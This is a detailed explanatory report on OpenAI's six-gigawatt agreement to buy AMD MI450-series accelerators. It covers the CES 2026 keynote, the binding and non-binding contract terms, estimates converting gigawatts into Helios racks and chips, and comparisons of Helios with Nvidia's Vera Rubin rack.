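# OpenAI as an anchor customer for AMD's MI400 chips: the CES 2026 appearance, the six-gigawatt deal and OpenAI's reliance on Nvidia

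## OpenAI, AMD and the CES 2026 keynote

In October 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, agreed to install enough AI chips from the chip designer Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) to use six gigawatts of electrical power. In a joint statement, OpenAI (2025) and AMD said that OpenAI would begin installing the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD also issued OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million new AMD shares at a fixed price. On 5 January 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, on stage at CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas, where AMD displayed the machine that OpenAI is to receive.

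The deal matters largely because Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing capacity, and OpenAI used Nvidia chips to build ChatGPT. The order gave AMD a very large customer in a market where its share was small. It also gave OpenAI a second major supplier of computing capacity, which its executives say they never have enough of.

### The chips and the market

An AI accelerator is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. An accelerator does this far faster than a CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. AMD and Nvidia call their accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units) because the design grew out of chips for drawing video-game images.

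Developers need accelerators for both training and inference. In training, they feed a model data and adjust its parameters to improve its output. In inference, the finished model answers users, and that work continues for as long as people use it. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so many chips have to share the work and exchange data at high speed. Chipmakers therefore sell rack-scale systems, cabinets in which dozens of accelerators, with their CPUs and networking, work as one machine. Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters in June 2025 that competition between Nvidia and its rivals had moved from single chips to such servers.

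According to the transcript in Rev's *AMD at CES 2026* (2026), Su told the audience that the computing needed to train leading models had more than quadrupled every year for a decade. She also said that the number of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, had grown a hundredfold in two years of inference. Both figures come from a company that sells chips for this work. CRN Asia's *AMD calls OpenAI ‘early design partner’ for MI450* reports a more specific reason for the growth, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave at an AMD event in June 2025. He said OpenAI had moved to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer and so use more computing power and memory for each question.

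AMD was far behind NVIDIA in this market when 2026 began. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025. AMD reported $5.4 billion for its data-centre segment in the last quarter of 2025, including sales from its strong server CPU business. The gap in accelerators alone was therefore wider than these totals suggest, though AMD does not publish the accelerator revenue needed to confirm this. Su declined to give the 2025 revenue of Instinct, AMD's accelerator line, when an analyst asked for it on the February 2026 call, according to the transcript in Mosaic Reports' *Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2026).

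Computing capacity gives a better comparison of the chipmakers. Voronoi's *Ranked* put Nvidia's shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025 at the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as the unit, or 65.5% of the total for the companies it covered. AMD shipped the equivalent of 226,000, about 5%, and Google, which designs its own chips, 976,000. Nobody outside the companies can count chips directly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which uses the same unit, draws on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Such numbers are approximate, but an error large enough to put AMD ahead of Nvidia seems very unlikely.

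Software was part of AMD's difficulty. Cherney and Nellis reported that AMD had struggled to win programmers over from CUDA, the software used to program Nvidia's chips, to its own counterpart, ROCm. Nvidia has kept growing since. NVIDIA's *Quarterly Results* (2026) put data-centre revenue at $89.0 billion for the quarter ending 26 July 2026.

### What the chip names mean

Accounts of the deal use half a dozen product names, often as if they were interchangeable.

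| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| Instinct MI400 series | AMD's whole 2026 generation of data-centre accelerators |
| MI455X | The top MI400 chip for AI, which goes into the Helios rack |
| MI440X | A version for businesses, with eight chips to a server that fits existing data centres |
| MI430X | A version for scientific computing and for governments' own AI systems |
| MI450 series | The name in AMD's contracts and accounts for MI400-generation chips that it sells for large AI deployments, the MI455X among them |
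| Helios | A rack-scale system of 72 MI455X chips, with AMD's CPUs and networking |

AMD caused most of the confusion over the chip's name. In June 2025 it called the chip for Helios the MI450. On 11 November 2025, in an account of its Financial Analyst Day, AMD (2025) named the MI455X as the Helios chip but referred a few paragraphs later to the "MI450 Series". The company's press release from the same event, reprinted by IT-Online, described Helios as running on "MI450 Series GPUs". The two descriptions agree if the MI455X belongs to the MI450 series, and Su's answer on the February call supports that reading. She told analysts that the MI450 series came in several variants, including an eight-chip one, and that the vast majority of 2026 sales would be complete racks. AMD's product page lists the MI455X under the MI400 series, which is also correct because MI400 is the name of the generation.

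The speakers at CES also used different names for the chip. TMTPost's *AMD Unveils Faster AI Chip at CES* quoted Fei-Fei Li, founder of the AI company World Labs, as looking forward to the MI450, on the same evening that Su had held up an MI455X. OpenAI's contract is for the MI450 series, and the chip in the racks is the MI455X.

The status of the MI440X is less clear. When AMD formally launched the generation in July 2026, it described a family of two chips, the MI455X and the MI430X (AMD, 2026). The analyst firm NAND Research (2026) still counted the MI440X as a third. AMD may have postponed the MI440X or simply left it out of the announcement, but in either case the Helios racks do not use it.

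### OpenAI's use of AMD chips before the deal

OpenAI was already using AMD chips by the time of the October agreement, mostly indirectly. In its June 2025 account of its annual Advancing AI event, AMD (2025) reported that OpenAI had research and GPT models in production on the MI300X, a 2023 accelerator, through Microsoft's Azure cloud. In their joint October statement, the companies said the collaboration had continued with the MI350X series. AMD (2026) later named the MI355X, a faster chip in the same series. The companies gave no quantities in any of these accounts, so it is impossible to tell how much of OpenAI's work ran on AMD's chips.

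OpenAI also helped design the next generation. At the June event, Su called the company a "very early design partner" for the MI450 and said that its engineers had asked above all for flexibility, because their needs changed so often. Altman came on stage and praised the chip's memory design as great for inference and potentially an incredible option for training. In *AMD unveils big AI ambitions and glimpse into chip industry's future*, Albergotti (2025) quoted Altman's first reaction to the specifications: "That just sounds totally crazy."

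According to Reuters, Altman said OpenAI was using both the MI300X and the MI450. Since AMD did not plan to release Helios until the following year, "using" the MI450 can only have meant design work or early preparation. AMD itself described "deep design engagements" on the MI400 series.

None of this was unique to OpenAI. Meta, Microsoft and xAI took part in the same event, and AMD said that seven of the ten largest model builders and AI companies were running production work on its accelerators. The size of OpenAI's commitment in October was new.

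### On stage in Las Vegas

AMD gave the official opening keynote of CES 2026. Su began by forecasting that the number of people using AI would grow from one billion to more than five billion, and that the world would need a hundred times more computing capacity within about five years. AMD had brought a complete Helios rack, a double-width cabinet weighing nearly 7,000 pounds (about 3.2 tonnes). Su held up an MI455X in public for the first time, followed by Venice, the CPU that accompanies it. Helios was still months from sale, and AMD (2026) called the presentation "an early look" in its press release. Su said that Helios was "exactly on track" to launch later in the year and that AMD had designed it with its "lead customers".

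Brockman joined Su about twenty minutes into the keynote and talked with her for about eleven minutes, mostly about why OpenAI wants more computing power. He said that in OpenAI's early years, a lab needed computers for little more than training and testing models, because the models were of little use to anyone. Better models brought users, who were now moving from single questions to agents, programs that work on a task by themselves for minutes or hours and, Brockman expected, soon for days. One developer might run ten streams of this work at once. Brockman would like everyone in the world to have a GPU working for them in the background. He said this would take "billions of GPUs" and that nobody has a plan to build on that scale.

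Su then asked Brockman whether the demand was really there, as sceptics question. Brockman answered that OpenAI had tripled its computing power in each of the past couple of years and had tripled its revenue as well. He said that every new model or feature led to "a big fight internally over compute", and that the company was holding back products because it didn't have enough. He also expected a country's economic growth to come to depend on how much computing power it has.

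The internal fights are decent evidence of a shortage at the prices OpenAI was then paying. The matching growth rates are weaker evidence. They are consistent with computing power limiting revenue, but any fast-growing company that spends its earnings on equipment would show much the same pattern. Brockman gave no breakdown, which is unsurprising at a supplier's keynote.

Brockman said little about the chip itself. When Su asked how OpenAI would use the MI455, he showed a slide comparing the MI450 with the MI300 and MI350 generations, which ChatGPT had made from AMD's published material. His point was about the balance of resources on a chip. Hardware has to respond fast (low latency) when a person is waiting for an answer, and get through as much work as possible (high throughput) when agents work unattended. Brockman said that these two needs place conflicting demands on chip designers.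 The rest of the conversation was about benefits. It covered two stories of people whose lives Brockman said ChatGPT's medical advice had saved, and a laboratory experiment in which GPT-5 had suggested changes that made a biological procedure 79 times more efficient. Neither speaker mentioned the six gigawatts, a price or a delivery date for OpenAI.

Rev's transcript also attributes remarks by a later speaker, Ramin Hasani of Liquid AI, to Brockman. ServeTheHome's *AMD CES 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026) lists the guests in the right order.

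OpenAI was one of nine partner companies in the keynote. The others were Luma AI, Liquid AI, World Labs, the space company Blue Origin, the robot maker Generative Bionics, and the medicine and biology companies AstraZeneca, Absci and Illumina. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also appeared. Amit Jain of Luma AI, which makes video models and is much smaller than OpenAI, made the most concrete remarks about buying AMD's chips. He said that 60% of Luma's inference already ran on AMD hardware and that Luma would expand the partnership about tenfold in 2026.

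Earlier the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the company's next platform, Vera Rubin, and said it was in full production. According to Republic World's *CES 2026* (2026), analysts saw the OpenAI deal as a major vote of confidence in AMD but thought it unlikely to weaken Nvidia's dominance, since Nvidia was selling every AI chip it could make.

### What was new, and who gets the first chips

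Little of the news that evening concerned OpenAI. AMD introduced the MI440X and presented the full MI400 range for the first time. It also gave further details of the MI500 series, due in 2027, which it projected would deliver up to 1,000 times the AI performance of the MI300X. That figure is an engineering estimate that compares a whole future rack with an older, smaller system, so it is a poor measure of the progress of a single chip.

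The rest had been public for weeks or months. AMD had previewed Helios in June 2025. The size of OpenAI's order and the start date for its first gigawatt came out on 6 October. In November AMD named the MI455X and the MI430X and set a target of the third quarter of 2026 for Helios. At CES, Su said only "later this year". Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators* called the MI455X "newly disclosed", although AMD had described it about eight weeks earlier.

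AMD said that the first MI400 chips would ship in 2026, but some readers understood that the first ones would go to OpenAI, an error that bears directly on OpenAI's standing as a customer. The Decoder's *AMD unveils AI accelerators and laptop chips at CES 2026* (2026) contains both versions. The body attributes the shipping statement to AMD, while the summary at the top has OpenAI receiving "the first MI400 chips this year". The summary may have meant only that OpenAI would get its own first MI400 chips, as the October statement implied.

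AMD did not promise to supply OpenAI before other customers, either in its press release or during Su's conversation with Brockman. The "first 1 gigawatt" in the October statement is the first of OpenAI's six, and other customers might take delivery before or alongside OpenAI. On the February call, Su said that OpenAI's deliveries were on schedule to start in the second half of the year and that a number of other customers wanted to ramp up the MI450 quickly. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) reported that executives from Anthropic and Meta shared the stage with OpenAI's at the Helios launch that July and described their own gigawatt-scale plans.

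## What OpenAI agreed to buy

OpenAI has promised to buy one gigawatt of AMD chips. It may buy the other five gigawatts of the six-gigawatt deal later, and AMD will reward it with shares if it does. The companies signed the contract, a product purchase agreement, on 5 October 2025 and announced it the next day. Most of the publicly known terms come from AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report that listed American companies file with the securities regulator after important events.

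### One binding gigawatt

In the filing, AMD wrote that OpenAI had "agreed to a binding commitment to purchase" the initial gigawatt of MI450-series products, but it did not describe the rest as a binding commitment. Six gigawatts appears only as a condition of the share warrant: OpenAI cannot earn all 160 million shares unless its purchases reach that amount. The warrant describes the shares partly as "an incentive for OpenAI to make substantial purchases". Buyers rarely need an incentive to make purchases they are already obliged to make, so this wording also suggests that the later gigawatts are voluntary.

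"Target" is a safer word than "option" for those five gigawatts. An option would normally give OpenAI the right to buy the chips on agreed terms. AMD's filing does not mention such a right, though the unpublished contract may include one. On the public evidence, OpenAI could stop after the first gigawatt without breaking a promise, but it would give up shares.

OpenAI and AMD were less precise in their joint statement, which announced a definitive "6 gigawatt agreement" without separating the firm part from the rest. A definitive agreement is a signed contract rather than a letter of intent, but not every quantity in it is necessarily binding. AMD's copy of the statement ends with a legal notice that lists "the deployment of six gigawatts" and its timing among the forward-looking statements, which are expectations that may not come true. AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026), its amended annual report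 for 2025, again describes an agreement "to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs".

That wording helps explain why the press treated the whole amount as firm. Goldman (2025), in *AMD stock jumps on OpenAI deal*, called the deal one of the largest AI infrastructure "commitments" not based on Nvidia's processors. That could well be true of the binding gigawatt alone, but most readers would have assumed it referred to all six gigawatts.

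The timetable is also loose. The joint statement gives a start date of the second half of 2026, but AMD's description of the binding commitment does not, and neither company has announced when the first gigawatt must be complete. The one firm date in the public documents is 5 October 2030, when the warrant expires and OpenAI loses any shares it has not earned. To earn all the shares, OpenAI would have to average roughly 1.5 gigawatts of purchases a year from late 2026.

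### Who does the buying

The terms AMD disclosed allow OpenAI's affiliates, or third parties that the contract calls "Authorized Purchasers", to buy the chips in OpenAI's place. A cloud company could, for example, buy Helios racks, install them in its own data centre and rent the computing power to OpenAI, and the purchase would count towards OpenAI's total. AMD did not name the authorized purchasers or explain how a company becomes one.

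Under this arrangement, OpenAI makes the binding commitment, but another company may pay AMD. OpenAI presumably has to find a buyer for the first gigawatt or buy it directly. In July 2026 AMD reported that OpenAI expected to bring Helios into use through "multiple deployment partners". The first neocloud the companies have named is TensorWave, which signed a six-year agreement with OpenAI in November (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

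### What the companies have kept secret

AMD attached the warrant to its filing but blanked out all six of the warrant's exhibits. They include the vesting schedule, which would show how many shares vest at each stage of purchases, and the further conditions that OpenAI must meet before it can use the shares. AMD did not attach the purchase agreement at all.

The price of the chips is unknown, as are the delivery dates and the penalties if AMD delivers late or OpenAI fails to buy. The warrant shows that AMD can end the purchase agreement early "for cause", in which case OpenAI would lose its unearned shares. It does not show what would count as cause or whether OpenAI has a similar right.

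The definition of a gigawatt is also missing. Any term the warrant does not define has the meaning given in the purchase agreement. That agreement almost certainly contains a rule for converting chips into gigawatts, since OpenAI's first shares depend on the delivery of exactly one gigawatt, but outsiders have to estimate the conversion.

### What a gigawatt measures

A gigawatt is a billion watts, and chipmakers and AI companies use "a gigawatt of compute" to mean enough computing equipment to draw that much power when running at full capacity. AMD is selling equipment that needs six gigawatts, and OpenAI and its partners have to find the electricity. Washington Technology's *OpenAI, AMD announce 6 gigawatt partnership* (2025) wrongly describes the deal as a way to "bring six gigawatts of power" to OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

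How much equipment that is depends on where one measures the power:

- **At the chip**, a gigawatt covers the accelerators and nothing else.
- **At the rack**, it also covers the CPUs, the networking and the other parts that share the cabinet. Data-centre companies use the term "IT capacity" for the power available to all of a site's computing equipment.
- **At the site's connection to the grid**, it also covers cooling, lighting and the electricity lost in converting power for the racks. A gigawatt measured here contains the fewest chips.

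AMD's filing refers to a gigawatt "of AMD Instinct MI450 Series GPU products", which suggests that the figure covers the equipment AMD sells rather than the whole site. The filing doesn't specify whether a "product" is a chip or a rack. A rack seems more likely, because Su expected to sell mostly complete racks in 2026 and AMD has since described the rack as the "fundamental unit of AI compute". The TensorWave agreement fits this reading. 每经网's *TensorWave与OpenAI签署六年协议，将提供457兆瓦AMD AI算力基础设施* (2026), a brief from a Chinese business news site, specifies that the agreement's 457 megawatts are IT capacity.

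In at least one of OpenAI's other deals, the gigawatts measure a data-centre site rather than chips. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a ten-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. Adding those ten gigawatts to AMD's six would be a mistake, because any AMD chips installed there would be counted twice.

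### Why the order is in gigawatts and not in chips

The agreement covers several generations of hardware, and in October 2025 nobody could have known how many chips a rack would hold in later generations or how much power each chip would need. Defining the deal by power avoids this problem. It also matches what OpenAI has to arrange in advance, since a data centre's electricity supply takes a long time to secure and stays the same when the chips are replaced. On AMD's November 2025 earnings call, Su said that AMD was planning "multiple quarters out" with OpenAI to make sure that the power and the supply chain would be available, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*.

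Neither gigawatts nor chip counts measure how much computing OpenAI will get. The number of chips a gigawatt can power depends on the chip. If a new chip draws twice as much power as the old one, a gigawatt powers half as many, but the buyer may still get more computing because each new chip may do far more than twice the work. Chip counts are also a poor measure because chips differ in capability. According to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*, the MI455X has 432 gigabytes of fast memory, 50% more than its predecessor, the MI355X, so an order for 100,000 of one is not equal to an order for 100,000 of the other.

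### From one gigawatt to racks and chips

The hardware for at least the first gigawatt is known. AMD's specification for Helios lists 72 MI455X chips, 18 CPUs and six trays of network switches per rack, but no power figure. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* reports that, according to AMD, the liquid cooling has to remove up to 245 kilowatts of heat from each rack. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and the liquid cools virtually everything in the rack, so the rack's maximum power draw should be close to 245 kilowatts.

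AMD also gave a coolant flow of 385 litres a minute, which allows a rough check of the 245-kilowatt figure. If the coolant behaves like water, it would warm by about nine degrees Celsius while carrying away that much heat, which is a reasonable rise for a system of this kind.

Suppose first that the gigawatt covers only the racks:

1. One gigawatt is 1,000,000 kilowatts.
2. 1,000,000 ÷ 245 gives about 4,080 racks.
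3. At 72 chips to a rack, that makes about 294,000 MI455X chips.

Each chip accounts for about 3.4 kilowatts, including its share of the CPUs, networking and everything else in the rack.

If the gigawatt covers the whole site, some of it goes to cooling and electrical losses. I assume these add 20% to the computing power, though efficient sites need less and sites in hot places may need more. Dividing 1,000,000 kilowatts by 1.2 leaves about 833,000 for the racks, which is enough for 3,400 of them, or 245,000 chips.

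The table shows how the number of chips changes with both assumptions.

| Power per rack | Gigawatt of racks only | Whole site, 20% allowance | Whole site, 30% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 kW | 327,000 | 273,000 | 252,000 |
| 245 kW | 294,000 | 245,000 | 226,000 |
| 270 kW | 267,000 | 222,000 | 205,000 |

If each rack draws 10% more power than assumed, the number of racks falls by about 9%. If a gigawatt means power for the whole site rather than for the racks alone, the 20% allowance reduces the number by a sixth. The contract's undisclosed definition of a gigawatt therefore matters more than a modest error in the power figure for each rack.

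Other adjustments could raise or lower the number. Helios racks need switches to connect them to one another, and a data centre also needs storage. If that equipment took 10% of the electricity available for computing, the count would fall from 294,000 chips to about 264,000. But 245 kilowatts is a maximum, and an operator whose racks usually draw less might fit more of them into the same supply. The count would rise much further if the contract's gigawatts referred only to the chips' own power. If the chips used three-quarters of a rack's electricity, a gigawatt would supply about 392,000 chips. I would not put much weight on that case, given how AMD sells the product, but the public documents do not exclude it.

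A fair estimate for the binding order is 250,000 to 300,000 chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in November that Oracle planned to install 50,000 MI450s in its cloud, which would need about 170 megawatts in Helios racks. OpenAI's first gigawatt is thus five or six times the size of Oracle's order, though this isn't apparent from the headlines because they give Oracle's order in chips and OpenAI's in gigawatts. By the same conversion, TensorWave's 457 megawatts would power about 1,870 Helios racks, or 134,000 chips, if those racks used all of it.

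OpenAI would receive about 1.8 million chips only if it bought all six gigawatts and every later generation used as much power per chip as the MI455X. If a future rack drew 400 kilowatts for 72 chips, a gigawatt of those racks would contain 180,000 chips, compared with about 300,000 for the MI455X.

### Announced, ordered, delivered and running

The plan is for six gigawatts of AMD chips, but OpenAI's firm order is for one gigawatt. People have also used "six gigawatts" to describe the order, the shipments and the working data centres, all of which are smaller. Chips that AMD has delivered may still be months from use.

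Some early reports did not distinguish between these stages. Capacity's *AMD and OpenAI forge strategic partnership to deploy 6GW of GPUs* (2025) described the first gigawatt as "set to come online in the second half of 2026", but the companies had said only that its deployment would begin then. The gap between the two could easily be more than a year. Dina reported that TensorWave, with less than half a gigawatt to install, expects to switch on its first capacity in the first half of 2027 and finish by early 2028.

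The stages also affect when OpenAI earns its shares. The joint statement and the filing both tie the later shares to purchases, although SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on the day of the announcement that they would become available as more data-centre capacity came online. If purchases are the test, OpenAI could pass a volume milestone before there was a building for the racks, though it would have other conditions to meet. The two documents differ on the first batch of shares, which OpenAI earns with the "deployment" of the first gigawatt in the joint statement and after its "delivery" in the filing. The filing is the better guide because it describes the warrant's legal terms, but only the redacted schedule could settle the point.

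Helios racks are hard to bring into operation after delivery. Tom's Hardware noted that Helios needs so much power and cooling that it is meant for modern AI data centres. A customer cannot simply put the racks in an older building, and new buildings are late. In September 2026, Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers as massive gigawatt projects* that delays to the largest projects had sent both companies looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. A 25-megawatt site could power about 100 Helios racks if all its electricity went to them. The gigawatt that OpenAI has promised to buy would need 40 such sites.

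AMD said in July 2026 that Helios was in full production and would ship in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). By November, Su was citing MI455X and Helios deployments when she discussed the third quarter, Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. Those deployments covered AMD's customers in general. In July, AMD published OpenAI's own forecast that its first Helios systems would come online in the second half of 2026 and that the pace would pick up throughout 2027.

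## The MI455X and Helios, and the work of moving OpenAI's models to them

The Helios racks that OpenAI is to receive are about as fast as Nvidia's newest racks and have 50% more memory, according to AMD's and Nvidia's own figures. They can do the same kinds of work, and OpenAI has already run models on older AMD chips. It is less certain how close OpenAI will come to those speeds in practice and how much engineering that will take.

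### The chip

The MI455X has 320 billion transistors, spread across many pieces of silicon in one package. According to AMD, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses its 2-nanometre process to make the eight pieces that do the arithmetic, and a 3-nanometre process to make most of the supporting pieces. A newer process fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy for each calculation.

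The MI455X has twelve stacks of fast memory beside its processors. Together they hold 432 gigabytes and can transfer 23.3 terabytes a second, 2.9 times the bandwidth of the MI355X. AMD now gives the Helios rack's total memory bandwidth as 1.7 petabytes a second. Tom's Hardware reported 1.4 at CES because AMD's earlier figure for each chip was 19.6 terabytes a second.

The chip's peak speed is 40 petaflops, or 40 million billion calculations a second, but only with four-bit numbers. The peak falls to 20 petaflops with eight-bit numbers and 5 with sixteen-bit ones. Four-bit numbers require coarse rounding because they can take only 16 values, so the chip handles them in blocks of 16 or 32 that share a scale factor. Inference usually tolerates the rounding. Training is more sensitive because small errors can build up over many updates, and developers still do much of it with eight or sixteen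 bits. AMD argues that the chip's finer scale factors make four-bit training practical.

In November 2026 AMD added a second chip for Helios, the MI450X, which has less memory than the first but the same throughput (Peddie, 2026, *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*). ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026) describes it as an option for customers whose work needs less memory. OpenAI's contract covers the whole MI450 series, so some of its racks could contain the MI450X.

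### How 72 chips share a model

AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* describes Helios as a reference design, a blueprint from which other manufacturers build racks. AMD doesn't sell Helios as a finished product of its own.

Each rack has 18 trays, each with four MI455X chips and one CPU. Another six trays hold 12 network switches. Every chip has three links to every switch, so data can pass between any two chips through a single switch. The links give each chip 3.6 terabytes a second, counting both directions, and let it read the other chips' memory directly. AMD therefore describes the rack as having 31 terabytes of shared memory. Reading from another chip is still about 13 times slower than reading from the chip's own memory, so programmers try to keep data near the chips that will use it.

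To produce one token of an answer, the rack works roughly like this:

1. Before any user arrives, the software divides the model's weights among the chips. It can cut each large table of numbers into slices. Many recent models are also "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token, and the software can put different experts on different chips.
2. Each chip multiplies the incoming data by its own share of the weights.
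3. The chips exchange their partial results through the switches and combine them.
4. They repeat this for the next layer of the model. A large model has dozens of layers, so the chips exchange data many times for every token.
5. The last layer yields a token. The chips add it to the conversation and start again.

The calculation stops whenever a chip has to wait for another's results, so the links between chips matter a lot. Older AMD systems joined only eight chips this closely.

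A rack with this many parts will have frequent faults. AMD estimates that a chip loses about 3% of its link bandwidth if one link fails, 8% if a switch fails and 17% if a switch tray fails. These percentages are the shares of the chip's 36 links that each failure removes. A failed accelerator is more serious because the job using it has to restart from its last saved state. Operators can divide a rack into isolated groups so that other jobs keep running.

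Each chip can use up to three network cards to communicate with other racks, with a combined bandwidth of 0.6 terabytes a second. That is a sixth of its bandwidth inside the rack, and chips in different racks send messages instead of sharing memory. This is often no problem for inference, since each rack can hold a complete copy of the model and serve different users. Training is harder because the racks work on different batches of data and have to combine their results after every step, so one slow rack can delay all the others.

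### Why memory matters for inference

Memory limits how large a model a group of chips can run and how many people can use it at once. OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, so the numbers in this example are invented.

If a model has two trillion weights and each takes four bits, or half a byte, the weights fill one terabyte, which is too much for two MI455X chips to hold. Spread evenly over a Helios rack, they take up 14 gigabytes of each chip's memory and leave 418 gigabytes free.

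The model also needs memory to store intermediate results for every token it has read or written, so that it does not have to calculate them again. An agent that has been reading files for an hour could plausibly have a conversation of 100,000 tokens. If the results take 100 kilobytes per token, that conversation needs 10 gigabytes. The rack has 30 terabytes left after loading the weights, enough for about 3,000 such conversations.

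Memory bandwidth sets a second limit. For each new token, a chip must read its share of the weights and the working memory of every conversation it is serving. An MI455X with full memory needs about 18.5 milliseconds to read all of it, so each user would get at most 54 tokens a second in this simple model. To answer faster, OpenAI would have to serve fewer people on each chip.

### Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack

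Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 also joins 72 accelerators in one rack. The table uses AMD's figures for Helios and Nvidia's for the NVL72, except where it names another source. Wccftech's version of Nvidia's specifications differs on two measures.

| Measure, per rack | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 31 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,700 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s (1,580 in Wccftech's version) |
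| Four-bit speed, inference | 2,900 petaflops | 3,600 petaflops |
| Four-bit speed, training | 2,900 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops |
| Eight-bit speed | 1,400 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops |
| Links inside the rack | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s (260 in Wccftech's version) |
| Links to other racks | 43 TB/s | about 29 TB/s, implied by AMD's comparison |

Memory capacity is the clearest difference. In the example above, Nvidia's rack would have room for about 1,970 conversations, while Helios would have room for 3,000. If the weights took up ten terabytes instead of one, Helios could hold nearly twice as many conversations as Nvidia's rack, because the weights would fill half of Nvidia's memory but only a third of AMD's.

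Whether Helios is faster than Nvidia's rack depends on which Nvidia figure one uses. AMD (2026) advertises 15% more four-bit performance, which is correct only against the speed Nvidia lists for training. Helios is about 20% slower than Nvidia's inference speed, so Tom's Hardware placed it behind Nvidia's rack in computing performance. AMD says in a footnote that it used Nvidia's "dense" rate, which counts only the calculations the chip actually performs, not those it skips. That is a reasonable basis for comparison, but inference customers would also want to know the higher figure.

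AMD's claim of 6% more memory bandwidth matches Wccftech's table. Nvidia's own page lists a lower bandwidth for Nvidia, which makes AMD's lead about 20%. Nvidia may have reduced its specifications during the year. According to the translated call in Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), Su told analysts in November that Helios's lead in memory and link bandwidth had widened, which would fit such a reduction.

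All these numbers are theoretical peaks. Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026) describes the rack's compute and bandwidth figures as measured, but AMD calls them calculations in its footnotes. XPU.pub's analysts found the MI455X similar to Nvidia's Rubin chip in most respects except memory capacity, which is a fair reading of the specifications.

### Benchmark results

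AMD has also compared the two racks running the language model Kimi K2 Thinking with long prompts, using modelled performance for both racks rather than tests. AMD (2026) put Helios ahead by up to 15% per chip when each user receives tokens slowly, 12% at a medium pace and 10% at a fast one.

The shrinking lead makes sense because, when both chips' memories are full, the Nvidia chip finishes reading its smaller memory sooner. Based on Wccftech's bandwidth figure, it can give each user about 76 tokens a second. To match that speed, an MI455X could use only about 305 of its 432 gigabytes, which would remove most of its capacity advantage. The extra memory is therefore most useful for agents that work unattended and matters less when someone is waiting for an answer.

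AMD's best-known claim, up to 30% more tokens per dollar, also depends on an assumption about price. A 10 to 15% lead in speed becomes 30% more tokens per dollar only if Helios costs about 12 to 15% less per hour. AMD used its own projection of hourly prices, so the claim is of little use for estimating OpenAI's costs under its contract, whose prices are secret.

By November AMD had test results from Helios. Hart (2026) reported 21,333 tokens a second per chip on DeepSeek-R1 in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*. The test was the "offline" version of MLPerf, a standard industry benchmark, in which the system receives all the questions at once and no user is waiting. AMD said this was up to 30% better than Nvidia's published result for Vera Rubin. This is stronger evidence than a model of two racks, but AMD supplied the comparison and chose a test that suits its hardware.

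The better independent test evidence is for the previous generation. Fierce Network reported that the research firm Signal65 had tested the MI355X against Nvidia's B200 on several open models and found the AMD chip competitive in speed, with a lower cost per token. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026) independently describes the new chip's technical design but includes no performance tests.

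Even fair tests go out of date quickly. Ramine Roane, an AMD vice-president, told reporters that the GPU comparisons circulating online mostly reflect which company tuned its software for a given model first, a caveat that also applies to AMD's own comparisons.

### The tenfold claim at CES

At CES, Su said the MI455X would deliver more than ten times the performance of the MI355X in certain models, according to Asia Business Daily's *New GPU Instinct MI455X Unveiled* (2026). AMD's Helios brochure gives the conditions for a tenfold gain, which AMD projected in June 2025, before the chip existed as a product. AMD's engineers estimated the inference speed of one mixture-of-experts model, split across eight chips, with prompts of about 2,000 and 16,000 tokens.

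The brochure repeats the tenfold gain, with a footnote that compares the peak four-bit speed of 72 new chips with that of eight old ones. That comparison cannot be the source of the number, because by AMD's current specifications the ratio would be about 36 for the two systems and four for single chips.

A tenfold gain is possible even though the new chip has only four times the peak speed and 2.9 times the memory bandwidth. Suppose each user wants 100 tokens a second, so each chip has ten milliseconds per token to read the data it needs. An MI355X can read 80 gigabytes in that time. If its share of the model's weights takes up 70 gigabytes, 10 are left for conversation data. With the same weights, an MI455X can read 233 gigabytes and has 163 left, enough for 16 times as many conversations of the same length.

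In July 2026, AMD reported an even larger gain of up to 34 times the MI355X's throughput on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, again at high speed per user. The tests used pre-production or reference hardware. At lower speeds per user, the advantage should be much closer to the difference in specifications. OpenAI would see a tenfold improvement on some of its work, but it shouldn't expect one on average.

### What OpenAI has to change in its software

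Programs for Nvidia's chips do not run on AMD's without changes. The arithmetic is the same, but each chip needs its own kernels, short programs that carry out operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Nvidia's developers and customers have spent nearly two decades writing and tuning kernels in CUDA. A model with badly tuned kernels still gives the right answers, but it may run at only a small fraction of the speed the chip allows.

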